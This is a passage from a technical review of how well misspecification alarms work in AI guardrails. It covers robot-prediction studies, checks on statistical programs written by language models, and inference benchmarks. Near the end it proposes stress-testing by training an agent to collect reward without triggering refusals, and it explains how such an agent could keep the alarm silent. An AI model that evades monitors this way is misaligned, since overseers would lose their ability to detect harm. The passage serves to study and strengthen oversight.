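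The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. In one setting, the people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. The adaptive method almost always kept a safe distance, while versions with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 or 10 came closer to the person and took longer to reach the robot's goal. In another setting, people walked to a goal that the robot's model did not include. All three methods kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. When the model was complete, adapting $\beta$ did not make the robot less safe or efficient.

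This experiment includes a missing explanation, an automatic response and a proxy for harm, but Fisac and colleagues measured the minimum distance and travel time, not the false-alarm rate or the detection delay. Whether their remedy of making predictions vaguer helps also depends on the kind of danger. It makes the robot's planner more cautious because a person who might walk anywhere is more likely to be in the robot's path. At the plant, spreading the predictions over steady, warm and spike would not reveal that a high-load run has a 0.20 chance of causing harm.

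*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to a robot arm that learns from a person's pushes. In one example, the robot could learn how close to the table a person wanted a cup, but could not represent a preference for keeping the cup upright. When a person pushed to straighten the cup, a robot with a fixed $\beta$ learned a false preference about the table and began to oscillate. A robot that estimated $\beta$ from each push largely ignored pushes it could not explain.

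Bobu and colleagues caution that they tested only small hypothesis spaces. In a richer space, some wrong hypothesis may explain each push fairly well, so the misfit looks like slight noise until the robot has received many more pushes. The extra hypothesis with a 2 per cent spike rate delays the plant's alarm for the same reason.

### Misspecified programs

*Calibration, Not Compilation*, the June 2026 study of statistical programs, includes a large two-part test of detection. For the first part, the researchers wrote 20 specifications, each pairing a correct program with a faulty one that still runs. The specifications cover ten families of models and 14 kinds of error, such as leaving out a relevant variable or assuming a bell curve for data with extreme values. Each specification had ten simulated data sets, for a total of 200 cases.

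The faulty program stands in for a guardrail without the true hypothesis. The checks flagged 88 per cent of the faulty programs and 2 per cent of the correct ones, but only by comparing each program's predictions on fresh data with those of the correct program. A guardrail in variant one has no correct program to compare with. The other versions in *Calibration, Not Compilation* are closer to its situation:

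| Checks used | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests that the program runs | 0% | 0% |
| Predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Predictive, sampler and simulation checks | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a simple regression baseline | 68% | 2% |
| The same, plus a search of standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Comparison with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

The detection rate also depended on the type of error. Even with the correct program for comparison, the checks caught only 56 per cent of cases in which the model ignored changing volatility, and 26 per cent of cases with a particular error in how a regression converts inputs into probabilities. Models with the regression error often reproduced the averages and spreads that the checks measured.

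The comparison allows a loss of up to 0.15 nats per observation. At the plant, A loses 0.148 nats per shift compared with C, so on average it would narrowly pass this part of the check. With a tolerance that is reasonable for ordinary statistical work, the comparison can therefore miss a 200-fold error about harm.

In the second part, nine language models each wrote 45 programs from neutral descriptions. Of the programs that ran, the share with a statistical error ranged from 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. If guardrails lacked a good explanation 15 per cent of the time, an alarm with a detection rate of 62 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would be right about 85 per cent of the times it fired, compared with 24 per cent at the base rate of 1 per cent assumed earlier. The error rates for short programs do not show which base rate is more realistic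 for a guardrail.

A weak check can also do harm when it passes. The researchers asked language models to repair faulty programs and compared 228 matched attempts. The models succeeded 46 per cent of the time when they received the results of the statistical checks, 36 per cent with no feedback, and 27 per cent when they were told that the software tests had passed. Engineers could make a similar mistake if they treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the hypotheses are sound.

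The study used fixed data sets, so it did not measure how long detection takes or what happens in the meantime. It also left out some complex models because the sampler failed even on the correct program, so the false-alarm rate for such models would probably be above 2 per cent.

### Benchmarks in simulation-based inference

Researchers who infer hidden quantities from simulations have tested alarms under more controlled conditions. *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) uses nine synthetic benchmarks, including sharpening blurred signals and recovering a signal from a subset of sensors. Its test had a false-alarm rate of 5.09 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent. But the faults in the benchmarks were ten to 10,000 times larger than those that are difficult to detect, and the paper acknowledges that they do not challenge the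 test.

A harder experiment in the same paper varied how the fault was spread over the directions that the model could not represent. When the fault was spread evenly over all of them, the median detection rate was 4.5 per cent, no better than the false-alarm rate, because such a fault looks like ordinary noise. In one setting with a fairly small fault, the test kept a detection rate of 80 per cent until the fault covered more than 83 per cent of those directions.

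*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) connects an alarm to an automatic correction. It calculates mismatch scores on simulated validation data, uses them to set a threshold with a chosen false-alarm rate, and adjusts the inference only if the real data's score exceeds that threshold. Moderate contamination can then do more damage than severe contamination because it distorts the answer without triggering the correction. A guardrail's veto has the same weakness if it leaves decisions unchanged until the evidence passes a threshold.

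Liu and colleagues compare the Bayesian posterior with a predictive one. In their regression simulations, more data made misspecification easier to detect, while more adjustable parameters made it harder. They set their threshold by repeatedly simulating data from the fitted model and recalculating the result, which was practical for small regressions but not for their seismic model.

### Rare harms, adversaries and hypotheses in words

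None of these experiments tested an alarm against rare harms. If each approved action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a simulation needs about 100,000 of them to produce ten harms. In a simulator, researchers can avoid this problem by adding up the true harm probabilities instead of counting harms. But the warning signs may be just as rare, and the test still has to run long enough for them to appear.

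The experiments also lacked an agent that benefits from keeping the alarm silent. Faults in the benchmarks appeared regardless of what the alarm did, and the people walking past the quadcopter were not trying to mislead it. For a tougher test, engineers could train the bandit's agent to collect reward without triggering refusals, and then delete the true weights. The important measure would be the expected harm per nat of evidence that the agent's actions produce. This could be high even if the agent causes few harms per step, because the agent could choose arms whose rewards the remaining hypotheses predict well.

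The third gap concerns guardrails whose hypotheses are written in natural language. Deleting a vector from a list of 1,024 is easy, but an explanation can be worded in many ways, and a language model may reconstruct it from related facts. For example, an engineer might delete the sentence "the valve sticks at high pressure" but leave a description of a worn spring that implies it. The alarm would then not sound because the explanation was still available, and the engineer might wrongly record a missed detection. One solution is to invent a rule for a simulated world, so that it appears in no training text, and check before each run that the guardrail cannot already predict the rule's effects.
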